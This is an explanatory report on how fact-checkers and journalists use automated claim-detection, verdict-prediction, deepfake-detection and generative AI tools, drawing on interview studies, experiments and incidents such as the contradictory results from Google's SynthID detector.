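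The explanation fits Full Fact's tools, but the Duke lab's email alerts are a problem for it. Journalists could dismiss those suggestions just as quickly, and one editor estimated that about a quarter were of interest, far more than one in 180. Yet few led to published fact-checks, likely because national fact-checkers already had more good claims than they could investigate, so finding more saved them no time.

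Full Fact's tools also replaced work that users already had to do. Cayley Clifford of Africa Check said the transcription tools greatly cut the time it took to listen to speeches and write down claims. The tools made live checking possible for seven of the Arab organisations. Funding and training mattered too, and Full Fact says fact-checkers helped to design the tools from the start. Nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar tools that differ in how easily users can reject their mistakes, so we can't separate the effect of easy rejection from these other causes. Easy rejection probably explains why users tolerated the errors more than why they wanted the tools.

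### The claims nobody sees

Users of Full Fact's tools, like the editor working with Squash, can discard a bad suggestion but cannot see what the software has missed. A missed claim takes up none of their time, so they have little reason to notice or complain. Full Fact published just over 643 fact-checks in 2025, or about two a day, while its software scanned hundreds of thousands of sentences. No team could read all the sentences ranked near the bottom.

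Some of the software's gaps follow from its design. A classifier that removes predictions may also remove a false figure about the present that a forecast relies on. Keyword lists can miss a subject when people use unfamiliar terms for it. The software works on sentences, so it could easily miss a fake photograph with a vague caption. That gap may be growing. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's fact-checks between January 2025 and March 2026, and many of these involved images or video.

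The ranking also favours certain kinds of claim. A Nigerian journalist quoted in *Show Me the Work* had learned from experience that Full Fact's live tool tended to flag sentences containing figures. The magazine author's claim about vaccines contained no figure, so a system that favours specific, measurable claims might have ranked it low. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes the choice of what to check as subjective and even personal, which suggests that no single ranking will suit every newsroom.

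Full Fact also finds claims in other ways. A member of the team follows politicians' broadcast interviews each morning, while others on a rota search newspapers, websites and social media (Full Fact, 2025). Readers also report claims that the team has missed. The risk of missing claims that the software doesn't flag is greater for organisations that use it as their main way of finding them, as five in the Arab survey did. A lawyer who uses an AI critic to review a long contract would run a similar risk, because the lawyer may never read the lines that the critic didn't flag.

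Comparing the software's suggestions with published fact-checks would not be enough to measure what it misses. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that fact-checkers do not check a random sample of claims and often drop investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing wrong. If the software helped choose which claims were checked, the comparison would also make it look better than it is.

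Full Fact's human monitors offer a better starting point. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and fact-checkers could do the same with claims. Suppose that on one day the monitors, working without the software, found 40 claims worth checking, the software found 60, and 30 were on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be 40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80. Together they found 70, so both missed about ten. The true number would probably be higher, because people and software both tend to find prominent claims and miss the same obscure ones. Reading a random sample of the discarded sentences would avoid that bias, but good claims are so rare that someone would have to read many sentences to find a few.

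## Automated verdicts and why fact-checkers resisted them

Full Fact refuses to ask its models whether a claim is true, and this is not unusual. Researchers interviewed fact-checkers in many countries between 2020 and 2024, and most distrusted software that gives verdicts, even when they liked software that finds claims. Their reasons matter for AI oversight. If they were reacting to poor tools, people in a similar position may well accept better ones, but if they were protecting their own role, such people may go on rejecting good advice.

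### How software predicts a verdict

Nakov and colleagues describe a typical system for FEVER, a public test in which programs check claims against Wikipedia. The program ranks articles by how well they match the claim, for example by counting shared words and giving rare ones more weight, and then picks out the most relevant sentences. A language model compares those sentences with the claim and labels it as supported, refuted, or lacking enough evidence to decide. Some systems also explain the label, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it or briefly summarizing the evidence.

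Other programs judge a claim by its wording or by how it spreads on social media, so they give a fact-checker no evidence to examine. In an analysis cited in *Show Me the Work*, only 31% of the research papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

Even a program that retrieves evidence starts from a claim that someone has already put into words. In the vaccine case, the fact-checker had to choose between a true reading of the claim and a false one, and a program could have found good evidence for whichever reading it used.

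A program also can't retrieve what nobody has published. A Ukrainian journalist interviewed for *Show Me the Work* asked environmental experts whether a figure was realistic when she could not verify it herself. In 2020, a fact-checker in Kenya interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) said that the country's latest demographic and health survey was from 2014 and too old to use. A program might have found that survey and used it anyway.

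Fact-checkers judge sources in context, comparing them with one another and asking whether the methods were sound and the dates fit. Automated tools usually consider each document separately, according to *Show Me the Work*. Developers also simplify the verdicts they train their programs on. They often merge "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information", although a fact-checker may call a claim mixed because there is plenty of evidence on both sides. They also often leave out organisations, such as Full Fact, that explain their verdicts in sentences instead of using fixed labels.

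Professional journalists who evaluated one automated verdict tool reported that it classified only 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Nakov and colleagues thought verdict software might be more useful inside the newsroom, where it could show fact-checkers its evidence and reasoning before they wrote anything. Jain and colleagues later found that evidence without a verdict could help human raters.

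### What fact-checkers told interviewers

Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking*, published in late 2020, draws on interviews with nineteen fact-checkers around the world. According to Nakov and colleagues, one of whom worked at Full Fact, most fact-checkers in that study did not expect to see automated verdicts in the foreseeable future. Some thought the work required intuition and creativity that nobody could ever automate.

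Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams and organisations on four continents between November 2020 and September 2021. They found that fact-checkers would accept AI for monitoring social media but not for deciding whether a claim was true. The objections varied in strength. One person would not trust an algorithm to call something right or wrong, "at least not at this stage". Another would use a tool that showed its sources, so the team could check whether it had taken them out of context. A third did not think a computer would ever be able to handle politicians' statements, because one or two added words can change their meaning.

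Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, spoke to nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations between December 2021 and February 2022, then surveyed 24 fact-checkers from 20 European countries. The fact-checkers most wanted help with monitoring and with finding evidence in obscure documents, videos and statistics. They enjoyed reaching the verdict and didn't see it as a problem, and the researchers concluded there was no urgent need to automate it.

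For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. By then, chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available, and six of the ten described bad experiences using them to find evidence. One asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. The interviewees were as sceptical of automated verdicts as the people in earlier studies.

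All these samples are small, and the participants were volunteers. In the 2024 study, the researchers filtered out more than 200 spurious expressions of interest, and the ten participants came from the 31 genuine ones. All the interviews were in English. Still, fact-checkers in different countries gave similar answers over almost four years, so the distrust was probably common, though the interviews are much weaker evidence of what caused it.

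### What a useful explanation would contain

Several participants in *Show Me the Work* said AI tools were unreliable partly because the tools did not explain their results. The researchers asked in detail what a good explanation would contain, and the answers closely matched how fact-checkers justify their own articles.

The fact-checkers wanted primary sources. For a claim about migration, a Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities rather than a newspaper that quoted them. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because they add their own interpretation. Many automated systems rely on such secondary sources, including Wikipedia, partly because primary evidence comes in many formats and is harder to process. Participants also wanted to know why the system considered a source relevant and reliable. An American journalist said she would still click through to every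 source to see whether it matched the AI's account.

They also wanted to be able to repeat the work. All ten said that a published fact-check should give readers enough links and detail to reconstruct it, down to which database to open and which page to read. They expected much the same from software. The American journalist said she could use an explanation such as that the tool had searched everything an account tweeted in the past 12 months, then narrowed the results with certain keywords. One tool she had used instead linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow.

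A record like this would make a verdict easier to check, because the fact-checker could follow the steps instead of starting again. It would also help the fact-checker notice omissions, a weakness of every tool described so far. From a list of the searches a program ran, the fact-checker could see that it never looked at the official statistics, which a summary of its findings would not reveal.

Finally, participants wanted the tool to show where its verdict was uncertain and why. One asked how a confidence of 65 differed from one of 74. The Polish fact-checker said that a 70% confidence score with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He would have welcomed a reason, such as that the figures came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. When evidence is missing, the explanation should identify what is missing, so that the fact-checker knows whom to call.

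Common machine explanations give little of this. Highlighted words can show which parts of a text influenced a prediction, but not whether the text is trustworthy or whether better evidence exists. A confidence score combines many possible reasons for doubt into one number. Some systems produce good summaries only by starting from an article in which a human fact-checker has already explained the verdict, so they help little with new claims. Highlighting can still be useful when it points to something a person can check. Participants wanted tools to mark the passage in a report that supported a verdict, or the moment in a video where something looked wrong.

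The fact-checkers disagreed about whether the explanation had to describe what the model had actually done. Three would accept a clear account they could pass on to readers, even if the model worked differently inside. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her concern also applies to AI oversight, because a judge who repeats the steps listed in an explanation can find out whether the evidence supports the verdict, but not whether the system reached it that way.

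### Was the distrust justified, or self-protective?

Fact-checkers probably judged the tools correctly. A program that judges 59% of claims correctly is too unreliable to use for publishing verdicts, and the chatbots some fact-checkers tried gave wrong answers. Nakov and colleagues note that an incorrect fact-check can seriously damage an organisation's reputation, and one of the people Hrckova and colleagues interviewed said that journalists can be sued for everything they write. Fact-checkers did accept automation for monitoring and transcription, where they could easily tolerate errors.

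But people protecting their profession might have made the same choices, handing over the tedious work and keeping the part that they enjoy and that gives them their authority. Hrckova and colleagues found that fact-checkers liked reaching verdicts, and some people in the earlier studies said that machines would never be able to do it, not just that current machines couldn't. *Show Me the Work* also quotes the director of a Polish organisation as saying there was "a sense of pride" in not using tools like ChatGPT. He was talking about generative AI more broadly, though, and his colleagues feared that critics would accuse them of using other people's work, so his remark is weaker evidence than it looks.

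Some objections fit neither explanation. The same director said that a program that labelled claims true or false without giving reasons would amount to censorship. That objection would apply even if the program were perfectly accurate and his job were safe. Fact-checkers also had practical reasons for not adopting AI tools. Hrckova and colleagues list five from NORDIS's *Report task 4.2 Fact checkers user needs* (2022), a study of mainly Nordic fact-checkers: they did not know the tools existed, had no time to learn them, could not pay for them, did not understand how they worked, or could not fit them into their routines.

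While the tools were weak, it was hard to tell whether fact-checkers ignored them out of good judgment or self-protection. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fact-checker and a program each label 200 claims true or false and disagree on 40, so that exactly one of them is right in each of those 40 cases. If the program is right in 10, a fact-checker who always ignores it is right in the other 30, and ignoring it is the better choice. If a better program is right in 30 of the 40, always ignoring it produces 20 more errors than always following it, which is called under-reliance. On true-or-false questions, whoever is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements, so ignoring a program is a good general rule only while it is less accurate than the person.

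A fact-checker with this habit could describe it the same way in both situations. Interviews do not record how often people's own answers were right, or what they would have done with a better tool. People may also not know their own motives, or may prefer to talk about accuracy. The survey by Hrckova and colleagues had a similar problem because its difficulty scale ran from "No problem, I like to do it" to really needing help. A low score could mean that a task was easy or that people wanted to keep doing it themselves.

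An experiment could better show why fact-checkers distrusted automated verdicts. Researchers could ask fact-checkers for their own verdicts, then show them verdicts from assistants of different accuracy, including one more accurate than they were. Participants would need to see each assistant's track record. If they had distrusted the tools because the tools were weak, they should follow the more accurate assistant more often and override it mainly when it was wrong. If they were protecting their role, they should keep rejecting correct verdicts even after repeatedly seeing that the assistant was right.

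Two variations would help to isolate the cause. Researchers could show fact-checkers the same verdict, evidence and track record, but attribute them to either an AI or a human colleague. If fact-checkers gave the verdict less weight when they thought it came from an AI, accuracy could not explain the difference. Researchers could also keep accuracy constant and vary whether the assistant gave reasons that people could check. This would identify fact-checkers who object to automated verdicts only when they are unexplained.

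The results would still need careful interpretation, because a wrong answer in an experiment doesn't damage anyone's reputation. A newsroom might reasonably reject a program slightly more accurate than its staff if readers would forgive a human error more easily than an automated one. Records from a newsroom that kept using a tool as it improved would show how people behave when errors have real consequences, if someone also established which verdicts were correct.

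### How journalists behaved in an experiment

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, measured some of this behaviour by comparing 27 journalists with 406 people from a crowdsourcing platform. Everyone rated how truthful eight news items were, saw a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI, and rated the items again. The researchers had made six of the supposed AI ratings right and two wrong.

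Participants saw one of three versions. One gave only the AI's rating. Another added highlighted passages and a readability score. The third added a short written explanation of why the item was true or false. People wrote these explanations, partly from articles by the fact-checking site Snopes, so they were probably better than most software could have produced at the time. Accuracy before and after people saw the AI's rating, averaged over all three versions, was as follows:

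| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI | 75% | – |

The crowdworkers' improvement was statistically significant, and with help they did better than the AI alone. The journalists' gain of one point could easily be chance. The type of explanation made no clear difference to the journalists, while crowdworkers did best with the written explanations and nearly matched the journalists. But only eight to ten journalists saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect on them.

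The journalists were 13 points more accurate than the AI, so they had good reason to give it little weight. This fits the view that experts can recognise a weak tool, but someone who always ignored AI out of professional pride would have done just as well. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require an experiment with an AI more accurate than the journalists.

The two wrong ratings are more informative about over-reliance. Schmitt and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

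reliance = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

The researchers scored how far each person moved toward the AI's rating, limiting the score to between 0 and 1. Someone who first rated an item 20, saw the AI's 80 and changed to 50 would score 0.5. On the two items that the AI had rated wrongly, journalists scored much lower than crowdworkers, and the researchers concluded that journalists were less prone to blind trust. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the measure also gives a 1 to anyone who agreed with the AI from the start and did not change, so some of the crowdworkers' higher score could reflect mistakes they made before seeing the AI's rating.

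In an appendix, Schmitt and colleagues report that the journalists, like the other group, did worse on these two items after seeing the AI's rating and better on the others. For the journalists, that would be over-reliance in the strict sense. The finding rests on only 54 judgments, two from each journalist, and they say only that the AI "might" have persuaded people. Even so, it suggests that people who say they distrust automated verdicts may still be influenced by them.

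Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, report what appears to be the same experiment, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They say that with written explanations, the median accuracy of both groups was higher but individual results varied more. They give no statistical test of either difference. When asked what else they would like to see, about 20% of participants who had seen only the AI's rating wanted an explanation of it, compared with 8–10% of those who had already received one.

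People want explanations, but the explanations in this experiment also increased trust. By the end, crowdworkers and journalists who had seen highlights or written explanations trusted the AI more than those who had seen only its rating, although the AI was wrong equally often in every version. *Show Me the Work* cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow an AI's incorrect predictions. None of the versions Schmitt and colleagues tested offered the repeatable steps and specific doubts that fact-checkers had asked for, so the experiment does not show whether those would make journalists more accurate or only more trusting.

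## Deepfake detectors and journalists' reliance on their scores

Deepfakes are videos, recordings or pictures made or altered so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Deepfake detectors give journalists an automated verdict, often a single number, with little of the explanation that fact-checkers told interviewers they wanted.

Journalists still have good reason to try detectors. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a recording that spread in January 2024, in which a Baltimore-area school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets said the clip was unverified, but their coverage still amplified it, and the principal received death threats. A disgruntled employee had made the recording with voice-cloning software. The police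 brought in two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish its origins, help that a local reporter could hardly have gotten before a deadline.

### What a detector measures

Developers train a typical detector on examples of real and synthetic media until it can tell them apart. It may pick up on inconsistent colours, visual noise, unnatural movement or clues in the file's metadata. Given a new file, it returns a yes-or-no answer or a score such as "85% human".

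Detectors work best on fakes like the ones in their training data. The Tow Center guide cites a 2023 review of audio detectors, which found that most did very well on familiar kinds of fake but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on detection, said in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date when new types of synthetic media appear. People who know how detectors work can also evade them, for example by smoothing out unnatural textures or changing the lighting.

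WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, reported that detectors often underperform in real-world conditions. Social media platforms and messaging apps compress files, which can remove the fine detail a detector needs. Forensic experts could not reach a conclusion with AI tools about a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures because the recording was compressed and had background music.

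Watermark detectors instead look for an invisible pattern that some AI companies' image generators embed in everything they produce. Google calls its system SynthID, and Meta calls its version Content Seal. A watermark detector doesn't need to find flaws in an image, but it can't identify images from other companies' generators. The watermark also has to survive editing. Meta said its detector could recognise its own images after cropping, but a Reuters analysis found that it missed some cropped ones, according to The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026).

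### Why a score is hard to check

The editor who reviewed Squash's suggestions could compare the politician's claim with the old fact-check and see within seconds whether they matched. A journalist given a score of "70% human" has nothing similar to compare. The features behind the score may be invisible to the eye, and the journalist usually doesn't know what fakes the developers trained the detector on or when they last updated it. The Tow Center guide cites a comparison of popular detectors by two WITNESS researchers, who called them a "great starting point" but found their results hard to interpret without that information.

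Running the file through the same detector again shows only whether the tool is consistent, and a second detector may have the same weakness. To find out whether the score is right, a journalist has to trace the file to its source, look for other footage of the event and call people who were there. Like other automated verdicts, a score saves no time if journalists check it fully, but it can help them decide which files to investigate first.

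Even with a correct score, a journalist may not know whether a picture is misleading. In December 2026, a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that someone had digitally altered parts of the picture to protect the family's privacy. The watermark was genuine, but the photograph showed a real scene. A journalist also can't tell from a score whether an edit changed a picture's meaning or only corrected its colours.

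### The Dungeons & Deepfakes study

The best evidence of how journalists use a detector comes from a role-playing study that Saniat "John" Javid Sohrawardi, Andrea Hickerson, Matthew Wright and Y. Kelly Wu presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), the researchers borrowed the format of the game Dungeons & Dragons to put 24 American journalists through breaking-news scenarios, each built around a video that might be fake. The journalists chose how to verify the video and whether to publish.

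They could also use DeFake, a detector that the researchers had built for journalists. The researchers designed it to combine signs of manipulation within and between video frames with analysis of the audio and the speaker's identity. A reporter tried an early version of the game over Zoom for South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* and had to vet something that would have been major news if true.

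The journalists mostly used conventional methods, such as contacting established sources. They tried these first and tended to use the detector when they ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. Non-journalists may make a similar adjustment. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 400 people's dependence on a deepfake detector varied with the risk they perceived and the results it gave.

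According to the Tow Center guide, a few of the journalists relied too much on DeFake, especially when its result agreed with their first impression or when their other checks had been inconclusive. When the result contradicted their other checks, it often made them less certain. Some reinterpreted what they had already learned, or became suspicious of other characters in the scenario. A wrong score could therefore cast doubt on a truthful witness even if the journalist did not accept it outright.

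The study is valuable because the researchers watched what journalists did during an investigation, which interviews cannot capture. But it is a weak basis for estimating how common over-reliance is. If "a few" meant three of the 24, and the journalists had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 3% to 32%. Mistakes in the scenarios also had no real consequences, and the researchers had made authenticity hard to determine, so participants may have needed the tool more than they would on an ordinary day.

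All 24 journalists had access to the detector, with no unaided group for comparison, so the study can show over-reliance only in the looser sense. The team has since also run the exercise in Bangladesh, and reports that time pressure, the story's impact and explicit suspicion of a video affect how journalists use the tool.

These results are compatible with the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, in which journalists followed wrong AI ratings less than crowdworkers did. Journalists may be more careful than other people and still rely on a tool when they have run out of other options.

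### When most flagged items are real

How much a journalist should trust a flag depends on how many of the submitted items are fake, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real items, and that 5% of the items a newsroom submits are fake. For a thousand items, the results are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
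| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged items, or about 32%, are fake. The detector classifies 90% of all items correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, but a journalist who called every flagged item a fake would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. As with claim matching, false alarms outnumber correct flags because the tool is looking for something rare.

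In general, if b is the share of items that are fake, t the share of fakes the detector catches, and f the share of real items it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged items that are fake = (t × b) ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b))

If half of the items were fake, the same detector's flags would be right 90% of the time. Percentage scores are misleading for the same reason. Suppose a developer tests a detector on equal numbers of real and fake files and finds that 90% of the files it scores as "90% fake" really are fake. In a newsroom where only 5% of files are fake, a file with that score would have about a 32% chance of being fake.

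The calculation helps explain when reliance on DeFake was risky. A journalist who has good evidence against a video, such as a witness who says the event never happened, may reasonably think there is a 50% chance that it is fake. A flag then raises that to 90%, so giving more weight to a result that agrees with one's suspicion can be justified. It is a mistake if the suspicion is only a hunch, or if the journalist stops checking too soon. When other checks have been inconclusive, the chance of a fake may still be near 5%. A flag raises it only to about 32%, so the flag is more likely to be wrong than right, yet this is when journalists are most tempted to let the detector decide.

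A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Of the 140 items the first detector flagged, the second would flag about 40 fakes and 10 real ones, so about 80% of the items flagged by both would be fake. But if heavy compression misled both detectors, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that an item is fake. Calling someone who was at the scene is more useful because compression can't affect their answer.

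### The Intercept and the crying activist

In January 2026, The Intercept, an American news site, published a finding that relied on a detector. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

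The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how the reporters followed Google's instructions and asked its chatbot, Gemini, to check the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version for a SynthID watermark. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably made or modified the first two and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept then reported that the White House had posted a picture doctored with Google's AI.

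After Google said it could not reproduce the result, The Intercept tried again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the crying picture "an authentic photograph". On a third attempt, less than an hour later, it said that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI. Google never explained the discrepancy. The first answer may have been a false alarm, or the later ones may have missed a real watermark. Outsiders have no easy way to test for the watermark without Google's tool.

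Other evidence supported the claim that someone had doctored the picture. Noem's version showed a different expression, Levy Armstrong's lawyer said she had not been crying, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. Only the claim that Google's AI was used to alter the picture depended on the detector, and nobody has shown whether that claim is true.

The reporters had sensibly compared the doctored picture with the apparent original. But Gemini might have given the same answers by comparing the women's faces, without running the watermark detector. Its second reply shows that it could judge a picture's authenticity without reporting a SynthID result. A chatbot that passes on a detector's output therefore adds another possible source of error, and a user may not be able to tell whether an error came from the chatbot or the detector.

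Fact-checkers have since found more problems with the same tool. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories got contradictory answers about a single video file it was investigating. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Their denials don't prove the detector was wrong, but Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

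None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a newsroom publishing a false story because it trusted a detector. In two of them, fact-checkers doubted the tool and investigated it. Published incidents are a biased sample, though, because a newsroom that trusts a wrong score and never discovers the mistake has nothing to report. Mistakes are even harder to notice when a newsroom wrongly drops a real video, because there is no article to correct. Together with the role-playing study, the incidents support the claim that some professionals sometimes give a detector too much weight. They do not show how often this happens, or whether journalists with detectors make more mistakes than journalists without them.

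### How newsrooms can use detectors

Recent guidance mostly treats a detector as one source of evidence among several. Felix Chen, introducing a newsroom guide that grew out of a Princeton and New York University workshop, describes detectors as components of a workflow rather than definitive classifiers of "real" and "fake". Emmanuelle Saliba, a former journalist who joined the detection company GetReal, told CJR that even her company's product was only one "layer of confirmation".

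*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the technology, lists what newsrooms examine besides a detector's score: who first posted the file, how it spread, its metadata, and whether the sound, lip movements and lighting are consistent with one another. It also recommends provenance systems such as Content Credentials, which attach a record of a file's origin and editing history. Journalists can check this record too, but only if the file has one.

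Sohrawardi wants developers to tell users when a tool works best and worst, including how poor lighting and compression affect it. With its TRIED benchmark, a framework for evaluating detectors, WITNESS similarly asks developers to consider how tools perform in different languages, cultures and technical settings. Better disclosure would help a journalist decide when to ignore a score, but it would not make an individual score easier to check. Better detection might not solve the problem either. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* reports that detection still lagged behind generation in the cases that WITNESS's rapid-response network handled.

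The Intercept's reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first question, which made the result harder to investigate. A newsroom could keep the file, the question and the full answer, and run the test several times before publishing. It could also report only what the tool found, for example that Google's tool had detected a Google watermark, and explain separately why it believes the picture is misleading.

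The order of the checks may matter too. A detector's result influenced how some journalists in the role-playing study interpreted their other evidence, so a newsroom could ask its journalists to record a provisional judgment before they see the score. This would take little time and would show how often the score led them to change a correct judgment to a wrong one.

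## Generative AI in fact-checking organisations

Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT write text or make images on request. A deepfake detector does one job, but a chatbot can search for evidence, translate an interview, summarise a report and draft an article, so a fact-checking organisation has to decide which of these jobs to give it. Fact-checkers nearly always tell researchers that a person must check the results, but there is much less evidence about how well people check them.

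### What organisations say about their use of AI

In February 2026, IFCN surveyed the organisations that have signed its code of principles about their work in 2025. It received answers from 141 of them in 71 countries, or 77.5% of all signatories, and 137 answered most of the questions about AI. Just over half (53.3%) said they had integrated AI tools into their workflows, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them. The most common use was research or information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), producing images, video or audio (37.2%), and writing or editing (30.7%). Several answers had changed since the previous year's survey:

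| Share of organisations that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| use no AI | 20% | 5.1% |
| have formal guidelines for using AI | 32% | 50.4% |
| name ethical or editorial concerns as a barrier | 48.5% | 54% |
| expect AI to play a supporting role over the next three years | 66.9% | 73% |
| expect AI to take the lead | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The survey's high response rate makes it good evidence that AI use is widespread among established fact-checkers, but the survey shows much less about how heavily they rely on AI. An organisation could truthfully say it had integrated AI if one person used a translation program every day, or if every article began with a chatbot's research. At least 24% of organisations reported using AI for research without having integrated it, so some of the 77.4% may only have tried it. The questions also covered AI tools in general, including transcription and claim detection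 as well as chatbots.

Part of the fall in non-users may come from people realising that they were already using AI. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) found that many Nordic fact-checkers did not know whether their everyday tools contained AI.

A smaller share of organisations than before, about eight, expected AI to take the lead. Those that did not expect this may have tried the tools and been disappointed, or they may have been describing how they thought fact-checking ought to work. These expectations were forecasts made in February 2026, not measurements of what AI could do.

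Answers about disclosure are also hard to take at face value. Of 130 organisations, 40% said they told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6% said they did not, and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. About nine in ten of those that answered yes or no therefore said they disclosed it.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found something very different in published newspaper articles. In a manual check of 200 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, only seven disclosed it. Fact-checkers have stricter transparency rules than most newspapers, and the detector may have flagged some articles that people wrote without AI. Still, published fact-checks would need a similar review before anyone relied on the survey answers.

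### Which tasks fact-checkers hand over

Interviews give more detail, but the studies interviewed different kinds of people. Dierickx and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals from four Nordic organisations, most of them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Only six people answered questions about generative AI, in conversations of 4 to 12 minutes in the winter of 2023–24. Wolfe and Mitra, in *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*, interviewed 24 people at 20 organisations on six continents. Most were engineers, research scientists or department managers, and the researchers excluded editors and senior managers at ten other organisations who could not answer technical questions.

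For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, the most recent of these studies, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, according to a companion article, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). Only people who already used generative AI at work could take part, according to the study's appendix, so the study is useful for learning how people use the tools but cannot show how many refuse to.

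Fact-checkers readily use generative AI for work with language and data. Norwegian fact-checkers used ChatGPT to help write computer code, chart large datasets and brainstorm. Danish fact-checkers used it to translate long emails into English and polish their writing. The engineers Wolfe and Mitra interviewed described more ambitious uses. One organisation had a model score posts from 0 to 100 for how urgent they sounded, where it had previously counted exclamation marks and capital letters. Another used ChatGPT to turn hundreds of documents a day into tables, which worked about 90% of the time. Others used generative AI to group individual claims into broader narratives, because checking each claim separately would take too long.

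Fact-checkers disagree more about using generative AI to find evidence. The Danish organisation did not allow this. A Finnish fact-checker sometimes used an AI search engine to look for sources she could not find otherwise, but thought it unreliable. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed 20 people at 19 organisations in mid-2024 for *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* and found growing use of chatbots for preliminary searches. At FactReview in Greece, staff used three companies' models to gather background before verifying a claim. In the IFCN survey, 77.4% of organisations used AI for research, so the Danish ban was probably unusual by 2025.

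People still decide the verdict. One fact-checker quoted in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false", and others wanted human supervision even for AI-written Community Notes, the short corrections under posts on X. Two Spanish organisations, Newtral and VerificaRTVE, told Cuartielles that they used AI only to gather and monitor material and their professional staff did the rest.

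Most interviewees explained this by pointing to errors and missing context, but in 2022 one Norwegian said he was "pretty much against automation because it takes away my job". He made an exception for repetitive tasks. Dierickx and colleagues say his was the only resistance they found. His answer shows that self-protection influences at least some fact-checkers' views, and others may have been less willing to admit it.

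Written rules appear to match these accounts. *Fact-checking* (Fengler, 2026) describes a study, presented at a German conference, that compared interviews with the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy. The interviews and guidelines both stressed human responsibility, and the guidelines often prohibited automated production of content. But the study compared what organisations require with what their staff say they do. Staff who know the rules are likely to describe their work as following them, so the agreement is weak evidence of what they do when they are busy.

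Public chatbots are an exception to the principle that a person checks everything. One organisation in Wolfe and Mitra's study had connected GPT-4 to its archive of fact-checks. When a reader asks a question, the software finds the most similar articles and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model reliable material, but its answer can still misstate an article or apply it to the wrong claim. The service had more than 70,000 users, too many for staff to approve each reply.

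### How they check the output

Interviewees told Bozkurt and colleagues that the tools sometimes invented sources and citations, gave varying answers, and made it hard to trace where information came from. A made-up source is easy to catch by looking it up, but it is harder to notice that a real source does not quite support the sentence citing it. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees had GPT-4 restructure some data and found that the result looked reasonable "on the surface" but was less coherent on closer inspection, and a hurried reviewer could easily have accepted it.

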